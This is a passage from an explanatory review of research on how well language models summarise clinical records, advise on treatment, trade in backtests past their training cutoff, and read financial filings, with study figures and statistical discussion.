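Omissions outnumbered inventions in all three studies that counted both. Yesil Science also reports that the Epic tool used on average 5.8% of the available notes. This may be less serious than it sounds, because records contain a lot of repetition and routine text. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from Stanford hospital notes with clinicians' summaries of the same stays. According to automatic labels, the summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%.

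A good summary therefore leaves out most of the record. But the clinicians knew the patient and could choose what to leave out, whereas a tool can't assess the importance of a note it never uses. If the new heart drug appears only in a letter from an outside cardiologist, the summary can include it only if that letter is among the 5.8%. Chance may also affect what a summary includes. When the Epic tool generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Both summaries in a pair may be accurate, but each may leave out something important that the other includes.

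Lin and colleagues also searched for omissions directly. They trained a small model on past stays to predict which sentences a clinician would include in a summary. For 25 new stays, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the summary, took the 100 sentences ranked most important and used a model judge to find those that the summary didn't cover. Two clinicians then reviewed the top ten candidates for each stay. At least one of them confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary on average, and both confirmed 2.84. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both considered at least one of the same omissions clinically meaningful.

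These counts could be too low, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per stay. They could also be too high, because each candidate came with a short machine-written explanation of its context, and Lin and colleagues didn't mix in any unimportant sentences to see whether the clinicians would reject them. The clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either confirmed, so what counts as an important omission is partly a matter of opinion.

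A Stanford pilot with the same model found missing information less often. According to TechTarget, 11 hospital physicians received a new draft every night for ten weeks, and the system had checked each draft against the notes in several steps. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports rates of 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content. The extra checks may partly explain why missing information was less common than the 24 in 25 found by Lin and colleagues. Their reviewers may also have found more omissions because they were given a list of likely ones.

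Many of the omissions in the pilot occurred mainly because the model didn't have the information. Some events happened after the system had written the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes. A better model would make the same omissions unless the hospital gave it the missing data.

### Same facts, different advice

To test whether irrelevant details affect a model's advice, researchers have to change those details while keeping the clinical facts the same. Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes an experiment in which Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT made copies of thousands of patient notes with changes such as extra white space, typing errors, different or missing gender markers, and uncertain or dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller medical model, then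 advised whether each patient should manage at home, come to the clinic or receive a resource such as a lab test.

All nine types of alteration made the models 7 to 9 percent more likely to recommend that patients manage at home. Colourful language had the largest effect. Zewe doesn't say whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. If a model originally advised 30% of patients to stay at home, an 8% relative increase would raise this to about 32%, and an increase of 8 percentage points to 38%.

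The direction of the change is more informative than its size. Models often give different answers when run twice on the same input, but this random variation should shift some recommendations toward a clinic visit and others away from one, so it does not easily explain a shift in the same direction for every alteration. In follow-up work, the same alterations did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the effect in current models could be much smaller.

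In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that models were more robust. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of language model trained on medical text. The GPT and Llama models judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by disease and answered questions about clinical notes, while BlueBERT did only the first two tasks. The researchers added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease") or deleted words, each at three levels of severity.

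This gave 72 combinations of model, task, type of change and severity. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 40 of them, fell by between 5% and 50% in 28, and fell by more than half in four. All four of these large drops came from deleting words. That is reassuring about misspelled records, since even the mildest damage tested was heavier than in a typical ward note. Deleting words can remove clinical facts, so worse performance afterwards doesn't always reflect a flaw in the model.

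Some of the improvements are less impressive than they look. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", and a model classified it as a tumour, which counted as an error. After Joshi and colleagues garbled words such as "cancer", the model gave the expected label. The garbling had removed relevant information, and the model scored better only because the dataset allowed one label, although gallbladder cancer fits both.

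The MIT result and this one are compatible because the tasks differ. A few typing errors rarely hide an answer that is stated in the text, but whether a patient should come in is often a close judgment that a small influence can change.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that answers changed much more often, but their figures are hard to trust. They took 150 MedQA exam questions and added an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", using six combinations of race and sex. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B, answered each version. Overall, 1,097 of the 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer to the original question, but the rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the average should equal the overall rate. At least one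 set of figures must therefore be wrong or count something different.

The added openings also sometimes changed the facts of the case. One altered question began by presenting a 45-year-old white man and continued with a 25-year-old woman who had double vision. A changed answer to that question is weak evidence of racial bias. Purkayastha and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run and didn't subtract the changes that would have occurred without any new opening.

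In their other test, models had to write a *counterfactual*, the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct. One question asked for the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a 50-kilogram patient. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kilograms, which correctly doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). In 57% of the failures, the change was plausible but didn't lead to a new answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a man with a bowel disease into a woman with the same disease.

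This result would be expected if the models had learned the usual answer but not which facts it depends on, much as in the paired cases of *MedEinst*. But the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small change would make that option correct. Automatic judges decided which changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

### New places and other kinds of data

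Some systems do well outside the settings where most researchers test models. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 responses from a model used in primary care in Nairobi. The responses fully addressed the clinical issues in 83% of cases and mostly addressed them in another 14%. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%).

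Several of those 50 errors involved local context. The model expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when it stood for "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The second error resembles concept drift, except that the meaning of the reading changes with place instead of time.

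Comparisons with doctors are also fairly encouraging. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared both kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco without knowing who wrote which. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* reports that the models made more omissions and inaccuracies, but that overall quality was similar and hallucinations were equally common. The hallucination result probably makes the models look better than they are, because a doctor may add a true fact from memory that a reviewer with only the notes could count as invented. The stays also lasted only three to six days, so their records were probably shorter than those that cause the most trouble.

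In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers preferred the model's one-line summary of an emergency visit in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. The models seemed to draw selectively on the most informative notes, which is another reason not to treat using a small share of the notes as a fault in itself.

There is little direct evidence on how a tool's performance changes between hospitals. Ideally, the same reviewers would grade it on records from both. Results vary widely even within one hospital. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. The clinic summaries drew on a year of written notes, while the nursing summaries drew on charted measurements and medications. The tasks and prompts also differed,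 so the type of data may not be the main reason for the gap.

Experience in Taiwan also suggests that models are less reliable with numbers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool, built for several hospitals, that sometimes produced an average body temperature nobody had recorded. The developers judged that stricter prompts and compulsory review by nurses didn't reduce the risk enough, so they displayed the recorded vital signs directly instead of using the model. They kept the model for summarising written reports, where it seemed more reliable.

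### What can a reader notice without opening the record?

Some invented content is obvious from the note alone. A clinician in Nairobi would probably question "female genital circumcision" in a routine description of a patient's condition. But an invented temperature of 37.2 °C looks like any real one, and a reader can detect it only by checking the source record. If the record contains a different temperature, finding it reveals the error, but if it contains none, the reader has to search everywhere a temperature might be before concluding that the model made it up.

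A clinician can often spot bad advice by comparing it with the facts, provided the facts are correct and complete. But neither the note nor the source record shows whether typing errors in the message changed the advice, so checking this requires running the model again on a corrected copy. When the model replies directly to patients, the person reading the advice usually lacks the training to question it, and a patient who follows it and stays at home may never see a clinician who would question it.

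Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because the reader has no statement to doubt. A few leave clues, such as a new drug with no diagnosis to justify it. Finding most of them requires reading the source, which averaged about 580 sentences per stay in Lin and colleagues' data. A ward doctor may remember that the patient was taking a new heart drug, but her family doctor, reading a fluent summary that names the antibiotic as the cause, would have no reason to ask about other drugs.

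## Do trading results survive past the end of a model's training data?

Trading decisions are easier to grade than discharge summaries, where someone has to read the chart to find an error. Prices soon show whether a purchase made money, and decades of old prices are available for testing. But a language model's training data may describe what happened in those decades. To test how a model would handle the invented week of frozen short-term borrowing, a bank might replay September 2008 and check whether the model sells in time. The training data probably includes many accounts of how that autumn ended, so the model may sell in time only because it memorized the outcome.

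*Look-ahead bias* makes a historical test look better than it should because the model, or the data given to it, contains information about what happened next. In the worst case, the test is worthless. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". If a researcher shows the model the loan announcement and it calls the news good for the shares, that answer is no evidence that it can judge the news.

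### Backtests, Sharpe ratios and alpha

A *backtest* replays past market data, lets a strategy make its decisions day by day, and calculates what it would have earned. Researchers usually summarise the result with the *Sharpe ratio*, which compares the return with the risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

A strategy that earns 10% a year while Treasury bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

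A good return doesn't require skill, since anyone who holds shares makes money when the market rises. Analysts separate the two with a regression:

r = α + β₁ · (market) + β₂ · (second factor) + … + error

Here r is the strategy's return above the risk-free rate, and each factor is the return of a simple portfolio, such as the whole market, or small companies minus large ones. The coefficients β, called *factor exposures*, measure how strongly the strategy moves with each factor. *Alpha* (α) is the average return left over, which might reflect skill. A portfolio held half in an index fund and half in Treasury bills has a market exposure of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. In a year when the market falls by 18.6%, it loses about half as much, which a careless reader could mistake for skill.

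### Five trading systems before and after the cutoff

The best-known evidence that results don't survive is *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The study ran five published trading systems (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The systems traded NASDAQ-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second, so a weaker market can't explain any drop in the systems' returns.

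All five systems did much worse after the cutoff. Their Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON), and their total returns by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem).

Memory is a plausible cause. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 averaged 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question, when asked about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers also altered the systems' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with a random series, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some of those alterations may not have called for a different decision, but a system that relied on its inputs should probably have changed its predictions more often.

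In another experiment, they deliberately made a model memorize data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on data about 30 large companies from 2020 to 2022. When they tested it on the first half of 2022, its accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, but its accuracy on data it hadn't seen fell by about a fifth. Judged by the first result alone, the model would have seemed to be a better forecaster after training.

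The fall in the Sharpe ratios may have causes other than memorisation. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 trading studies, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that moving a test past the training cutoff also changes the market conditions, so a decline alone can't identify memorisation. Even two periods with the same index return can differ in which shares rose and how steadily.

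Chance could also explain much of the decline. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the length of the test in years. This is about 1.4 for half a year, and about 2 for the difference between two half-years. A fall from 3.0 to 1.3, or 57%, would therefore be smaller than one standard error. All five systems declined, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they used the same model and traded the same market in the same months. Li, Zeng and colleagues also write that the returns collapse to a statistical zero, but falls of 51% to 62% leave 38% to 49% of the original Sharpe ratio.

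### Measuring what a model remembers

A more direct approach is to measure the model's memory of each date and check whether its forecasts are better where the memory is stronger. Gao and colleagues did this with the question they had asked about Kodak, which allows three answers: "up", "down" and "unknown". They define the *lookahead propensity*, or LAP, as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. LAP is close to 1 if the model commits to a direction and close to 0 if it chooses "unknown". It measures willingness to answer rather than accuracy, but on dates with above-median LAP the remembered direction did predict the actual return. On the other dates it didn't.

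In a separate prompt, the model read a headline and judged whether it was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Call this score S. Using 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, the researchers estimated

next-day return (%) = 0.141 · S + η · LAP + 0.162 · (S × LAP) + other terms

The product S × LAP is an *interaction term*, which lets the score's predictive value depend on the model's memory. When LAP is 0, a score one step higher goes with a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher. When LAP is 1, the difference is 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points. If memory had no effect, the interaction term's coefficient, here 0.162, should be close to zero. Its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 3.64, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

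In 2024, after the model's cutoff, LAP was almost zero for every company and the interaction was no longer significant. But the headline score still predicted returns. In a regression without the memory terms, its coefficient was 0.436, compared with 0.21 in the earlier years. Memory therefore seems to have inflated the earlier results without being their main source.

One objection is that models remember days with heavy newspaper coverage, and headlines may matter more on those days anyway. The 2024 data can't settle this because LAP hardly varied.

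In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured models' memory using only their ordinary answers. Fifteen models received monthly snapshots of American economic data and proposed trades. Some prompts gave the true date, some hid it, and some gave a false date 66 months from the true one. Jia compared the share of pessimistic calls in crisis months with the share in calm months.

Many models' answers depended more on the date they were given than on the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted its answers by the false dates than by the true ones. All six models from the 2026 generation showed this effect, but none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it did. Newer models may therefore need more careful tests than older ones.

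The same audit estimated each model's practical cutoff, the last month for which more than a tenth of the model's answers still included a claim to recall the market's direction. This came six months before the developer's stated date for GPT-5.5 and three months before it for Claude Sonnet 5. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents and the records they leave, summarises the result as three to six months early for the 2026 models, but one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, had a practical cutoff one month after its stated date.

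A backtest that begins at a model's stated cutoff will include months the model remembers if its training data actually runs later. Training data that ends earlier than stated is fairly harmless, because the test only starts later than it had to. Remembered months can have a large effect on results. In Jia's data, one model correctly dated 11 of 16 supposedly unseen snapshots, but only 3 of 8 after Jia excluded the months it still remembered. A low recall score does not prove that a model has no memory of a period, since a different question might bring the memory out.

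### Six models in three markets

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six current models in 91 runs of rta-bench-1, a backtest meant to separate skill from memory, exposure and luck. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. They traded in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022, and the rally from January to November 2026.

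Each run starts with $100,000 and can hold shares in up to 10 of 56 large American companies. After every fifth trading day, the model receives prices, indicators and recent headlines, and lists its orders. The simulator carries them out at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs. Most models traded each period both with real names and dates and "blind", with codes replacing the names and numbered days replacing the dates. All six models' training data ends after 2022, so only the 2026 period could be new to them. For three of them, it ends during 2026, so even that period was only partly new.

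The average returns in the blind runs were:

| | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 bear market | 2026 rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
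| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, but they held an average of only 44% of their money in shares, so the falling market cost them less. To separate such effects from skill, Wang regressed each run's returns on four factors: the market, company size, growth shares and momentum (recent winners minus recent losers). No run had a significant alpha (the return left unexplained by the factors), and the largest t-statistic was 1.79.

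In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. This share is calculated from the absolute sizes of the parts, because gains and losses can cancel out. For example, if exposures added 7 points to a return and alpha subtracted 2, the exposures' share would be 7/9, or 78%.

The lack of significant alphas is weak evidence that the models had no edge, because alpha in a single run had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, and a model would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. That leaves very little room for a positive edge. Wang also compared the 9,101 purchases and sales with random choices from the same sector on the same day. The runs' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give the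 50th.

The models had memorized some of these market moves. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero.

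This memory didn't make GPT-5.6 Luna a better trader. Its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' names, and across the models, the main difference in runs with real names was that they held more shares. No model had a significant alpha in 2020 or 2022, although both years might have been covered in all the models' training data. The models therefore had no edge to lose after the cutoff, which makes these results quite different from those of *Profit Mirage*. A model may recall a price move when asked about it directly but not use that knowledge when the prompt is full of indicators and account details, so recall alone is a poor measure of how much look-ahead bias a backtest contains.

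The 2020 runs also suggest that the models may trade poorly in a crisis. In the blind runs, they sold near the bottom and bought back late. When the market peaked on 19 February, 69% of their money was in shares. By 23 March, the day prices bottomed out, this share had dropped to 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the rebound, it was still only 42%.

The study is limited because it leaves out the most capable models and its general-purpose trading agents had no private data or special signals. Its companies are also among the largest in America, whose share prices react quickly to news. Wang chose them from today's largest companies, which are the ones that did well. Holding all 56 equally would have earned 40.1% in 2020. Choosing companies this way favours the models, so it can't explain their lack of alpha.

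### When a headline has a date but no time

A backtest can use information from the future even if the model has no memory of it. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 16:00, and the company reports strong earnings at 16:05. The shares open at $104 the next morning and close that day at $103.80. A database that stores only the date of the headline will match the headline with the $100 close. A backtest that trades at closing prices then buys at $100 and gains 3.8%, but a real trader could only have bought at $104 and would have lost about 0.2%.

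Wang measured this effect with a simple rule that used no language model. The rule was to buy a share for one day after a headline reported better earnings than expected or a raised outlook, and to bet against it after a disappointing result or a lowered outlook. When Wang matched headlines from 2026 by date and traded at closing prices, the rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points (0.320%) per trade over 444 trades. Matching headlines by the minute and trading from the next opening price produced an average loss of 6.7 basis points over 458 trades.

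The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. They earned 103.0 basis points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second. Assuming one trade per headline, the other 266 trades in the date-matched test earned on average

(444 × 32.0 − 178 × 103.0) / 266 ≈ −15.5

basis points. The rule's whole apparent profit therefore came from news that nobody could have traded on at those prices.

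Software checks can miss this kind of leak. Wang's check replaces all data after a chosen day with random values and tests whether this changes anything the model was given up to that day. If it does, information from the future has leaked in. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks, four kinds in each of 12 recorded runs. The check found 36 when the chosen days were at fixed points in each period. It missed 12 in the 2026 runs because each of those leaks affected only one day and the model did not trade on any of the chosen days. After Wang moved the chosen days to trading days, the check found all 48.

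### Evidence of real forecasting ability

One way to avoid a model's memory of the future is to train it only on text from before the test. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a series of such models, trained on text with known dates, and finds that look-ahead bias is modest when models predict share returns from financial news. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that follow instructions. A strategy based on its model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two larger models without the date restriction:

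0.95 / 1.53 ≈ 62% and 0.95 / 1.76 ≈ 54%

According to the paper, at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability therefore remains without leaked information. This is a lower bound because the larger models were trained on much more text and may process news better, so memory may not explain the whole gap. However, these ratios are subject to sampling error. The larger models also had only 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, and today's biggest models may have memorized far more, so the share could be lower for them.

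This result agrees with the 2024 test of headline scores by Gao and colleagues, which also found predictive value after the cutoff. Both results suggest that models can extract some information about returns from text, but they don't measure how well models read unfamiliar news and filings.

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) found a similar result for currencies. Izadyar gave GPT-4o about 175,000 economic releases from 1996 to 2024 and had it predict whether each would strengthen or weaken a currency. The inputs included the new figure, the previous one and the forecast, but no date. Buying the two currencies with the best scores and selling the two with the worst gave a Sharpe ratio above 0.7.

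GPT-4o correctly named the year of a release only 5.6% of the time, not far above the 3.4% expected from random guesses over 29 years. Izadyar also compared it with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. If memory had produced the profits, GPT-3.5 should have done worse than GPT-4o in those two years, but it did not do significantly worse. Two years is a short period, so a sizeable effect of memory could have gone undetected.

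In *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning*, Asaad, Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026) tried to help GPT-4o mini adapt to changes in the market. They used it to predict the next day's volatility, which they defined as the square of the daily return. Volatility is easier to predict than the direction of prices, because turbulent days tend to follow one another. Their method builds a pool of 500 worked examples from past data and labels each one calm or turbulent. It then estimates the current state of the market from the last three days and adds five examples to the prompt, drawing more of them from the turbulent group if the market seems turbulent.

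For the S&P 500, the average errors on the paper's scale were:

| Method | All days | Calm days | Turbulent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (a standard statistical model) | 1.17 | 0.25 | 4.85 |
| GJR-GARCH (another standard model) | 1.33 | 0.72 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 1.72 | 0.87 | 5.09 |
| GPT-4o mini, random examples | 1.22 | 0.65 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o mini, examples chosen by market state | 1.14 | 0.65 | 2.73 |

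Across all days, the error of the paper's model was about 3% lower than that of HAR, the best standard model. On calm days, it was more than twice HAR's. The paper's introduction reports a 27% cut in overall error, but that figure covers only turbulent days and compares the model with GJR-GARCH.

The examples helped a great deal, but choosing them by market state contributed only a small part of the gain. Random examples alone reduced the error on turbulent days from 5.09 to 3.12. The method's advantage over the best standard model on those days ranged from about 5% for the NASDAQ index to about 40% for the euro-dollar exchange rate. Asaad and colleagues don't give the dates of their test period or separate the days before and after GPT-4o mini's training cutoff. The method may well help in turbulent markets, but the experiment doesn't show that it works in markets the model has never read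 about.

### What can a short test show?

Testing only after the cutoff removes the model's memory of the outcome, but it leaves little data. For a strategy with a steady Sharpe ratio, the expected t-statistic is approximately

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

Reaching a t-statistic of 2 therefore takes one year with a Sharpe ratio of 2, four years with a ratio of 1, and 16 years with a ratio of 0.5. Few firms will use the same model for 16 years. By early December 2026, a model with a June 2026 cutoff has had about five months of unseen market data, so it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.1 to reach that threshold.

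Wang's runs, each roughly a year long, confirm that such tests are imprecise. The median 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide, almost exactly what the 1/√T rule predicts for one year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Published studies rarely have enough data to show whether their trading results survive past the end of the model's training data. Of the ten studies in Xu and colleagues' review that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or more. Of the 16 studies for which the model's memory was relevant, 11 reported nothing about it and none documented it fully.

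Searching through many strategies makes a good result even less convincing, because the best of them will look good by luck. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, corrects for this with a standard formula for the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies:

s · [(1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N · e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the strategies' Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. In a one-year test of 100 unrelated strategies, s is about 1, so the formula gives

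0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.5

An AI agent can easily try 100 strategies before its user sees any result, and a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 would then be unremarkable.

Gencay had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 search for strategies, with up to 100 candidates per search. None passed the full evaluation, although simply holding the market did. The correction protects only against luck. When Gencay planted a strategy that used future prices, it had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test, so a firm has to rule out leaks separately.

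A short test is more useful when the question can be answered from many observations. Gao and colleagues had only one year of data after the cutoff, but it contained 7,568 headlines, and the t-statistic for the headline score was 6.47. A year can therefore be enough to show that a model's scores carry information about returns, even if it is far too short to show that a portfolio based on them has alpha.

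A short test can also show whether a model follows instructions. In six pairs of runs, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky. The average share it held in stocks fell in all six pairs, by 30.3 percentage points on average. But data from a year without a freeze in short-term borrowing can't show how a model would trade during one, even with thousands of observations.

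## How do models read financial reports and news they have not seen before?

An analyst can check a model's reading of a new company filing the same day, because the answers are in the document, whereas it can take years of trading to show whether a strategy has an edge. American companies also tag each figure in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which records what the figure measures, its period and its unit. Researchers can use these tags as an answer key and build a test within weeks of a filing's publication, before any model has trained on it.

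In such tests, models rarely miscopy a number. They more often get wrong what the number refers to, such as the year, unit, company or accounting definition. These errors are easy to miss because the number does appear in the filing.

### Finding a figure in a new filing

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about 90 filings from 45 large American companies. All but one of the filings date from 2026, and eight of the models came out before then, so those eight can't have memorized the latest figures. Each question came with three pages. For 875 questions, one of the pages contained the answer, and the model had to give the number, its page and a word-for-word quote that included the number. For the other 125, the correct response was "not found".

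The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly with a valid quote. This rose to 84.5% when a program checked each answer and gave the model a second try if the check failed. Accuracy on the first try depended heavily on where the figure was:

| Content | Qwen3.5-9B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 94% | 79% |
| Main statements, prior period | 93% | 67% |
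| Quarter or year to date | 96% | 72% |
| Tables in the notes | 88% | 67% |
| Units and per-share figures | 79% | 50% |
| Business segments | 71% | 46% |
| Numbers in prose | 58% | 41% |

The ten models gave 944 wrong answers that passed every automatic check. Of these, 57% had the wrong unit or scale, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. For example, when asked about a change in derivatives at Bank of America over nine months of 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145, which was in the next column. The second try never reduced such errors, and it significantly increased them for four models. A model can pass the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number.

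The largest models make fewer errors of this kind. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions, with a search tool covering 2,163 documents. The documents date from 2022 to 2026, so the models had probably seen many of them before. In GPT-6 Astra's answers, 98.8% of the numbers matched their source, and the answers correctly stated what 94.7% of the numbers referred to. For ordinary financial statements, both figures were above 99%.

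All three models did badly on questions that asked for the combined holdings of an investment manager and its affiliates. Fewer than half of the numbers in their answers referred to the right thing. GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 shares of the games company Take-Two. One firm in the group held 256 shares, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645.

The search tool probably caused part of this problem, since standard searches in a separate check found all the necessary text for only 57% of questions. The test also covers only nine such groups. Scoring these answers is difficult too. When Zhu and colleagues fixed bugs in their scoring program, the share of Claude's numbers that referred to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed.

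### When last year's figures change

A figure can also change meaning between two reports from the same company. Tesla's 2015 annual report gives automotive revenue of $3,741.0 million. The 2016 report gives $3,431.6 million for the same year under the same XBRL tag, because Tesla had moved $309.4 million of leasing revenue to a separate line. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) uses this case to show how hard it is to follow one line through many years of filings.

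Suppose an analyst asks a model how fast automotive revenue grew from 2014 to 2015. The model takes the 2014 figure, $3,007.0 million, from an older report and the 2015 figure from the 2016 report:

3,431.6 / 3,007.0 − 1 ≈ 14.1%

The 2014 figure includes leasing and the 2015 figure doesn't. With leasing in both years, growth was much faster:

3,741.0 / 3,007.0 − 1 ≈ 24.4%

Both of the model's inputs are genuine and its arithmetic is correct, so a program that checks quotes would accept the answer. This is concept drift, because the right answer to "What was Tesla's automotive revenue in 2015?" changed when the company changed how it categorized revenue. The model could avoid the error by taking the figures for both years from one report, but an American annual report usually shows only three years of revenue.

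Martin, who works for the software vendor Kepler AI, compared consecutive annual reports from 200 randomly chosen companies. Lines merged, split or moved in 14% of the comparisons of income statements and 22% of those of cash flow statements. If the changes were independent, the chance of meeting at least one in ten years of income statements would be

1 − (1 − 0.14)⁹ ≈ 74%

These figures count changes to any line, so the particular line an analyst needs will change less often. Because companies don't publish a full record of what moved where, the figures come from an algorithm that looks for the simplest explanation of the changed numbers.

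A change in reporting rules can have the same effect. Large investment managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023, and have reported it in dollars since then. An entry of 5,000 therefore means $5 million in an old filing and $5,000 in a new one.

The evidence that models make mistakes like the one in the Tesla example is mostly indirect. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a model that had to fill in a table of year-on-year growth rates for a Chinese company. For net assets, it used the balance from the start of the year instead of the one from the same date a year earlier, so it gave a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. When asked only about net assets, for a different company, the model had correctly identified which balance to look for.

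### Longer research questions

Analysts also answer questions that require several documents and some judgment. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 such questions, and a panel of three language models grades the answers. An answer that gets an essential fact wrong scores zero. In June 2026 the best score was 57.86%, from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 65.4%, according to LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*. That figure comes from Vals AI, an outside evaluator, though Google also quotes it.

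In the June results, the best models scored above 70% on summarising filings, basic calculations and earnings, and in the mid-60s on tracking changes in what companies disclose, including changes to their segments. No model scored above 23% on building financial models or on analysing the prices paid in past acquisitions.

Some of the lost marks may be due to debatable answer keys. One published question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The model answered that the company as a whole did not but some of its local plans did, citing $87.5 million that a subsidiary had to pay customers in Missouri. According to the answer key, Centene owed no rebate in either year, so the model lost marks for an answer that may well have been right.

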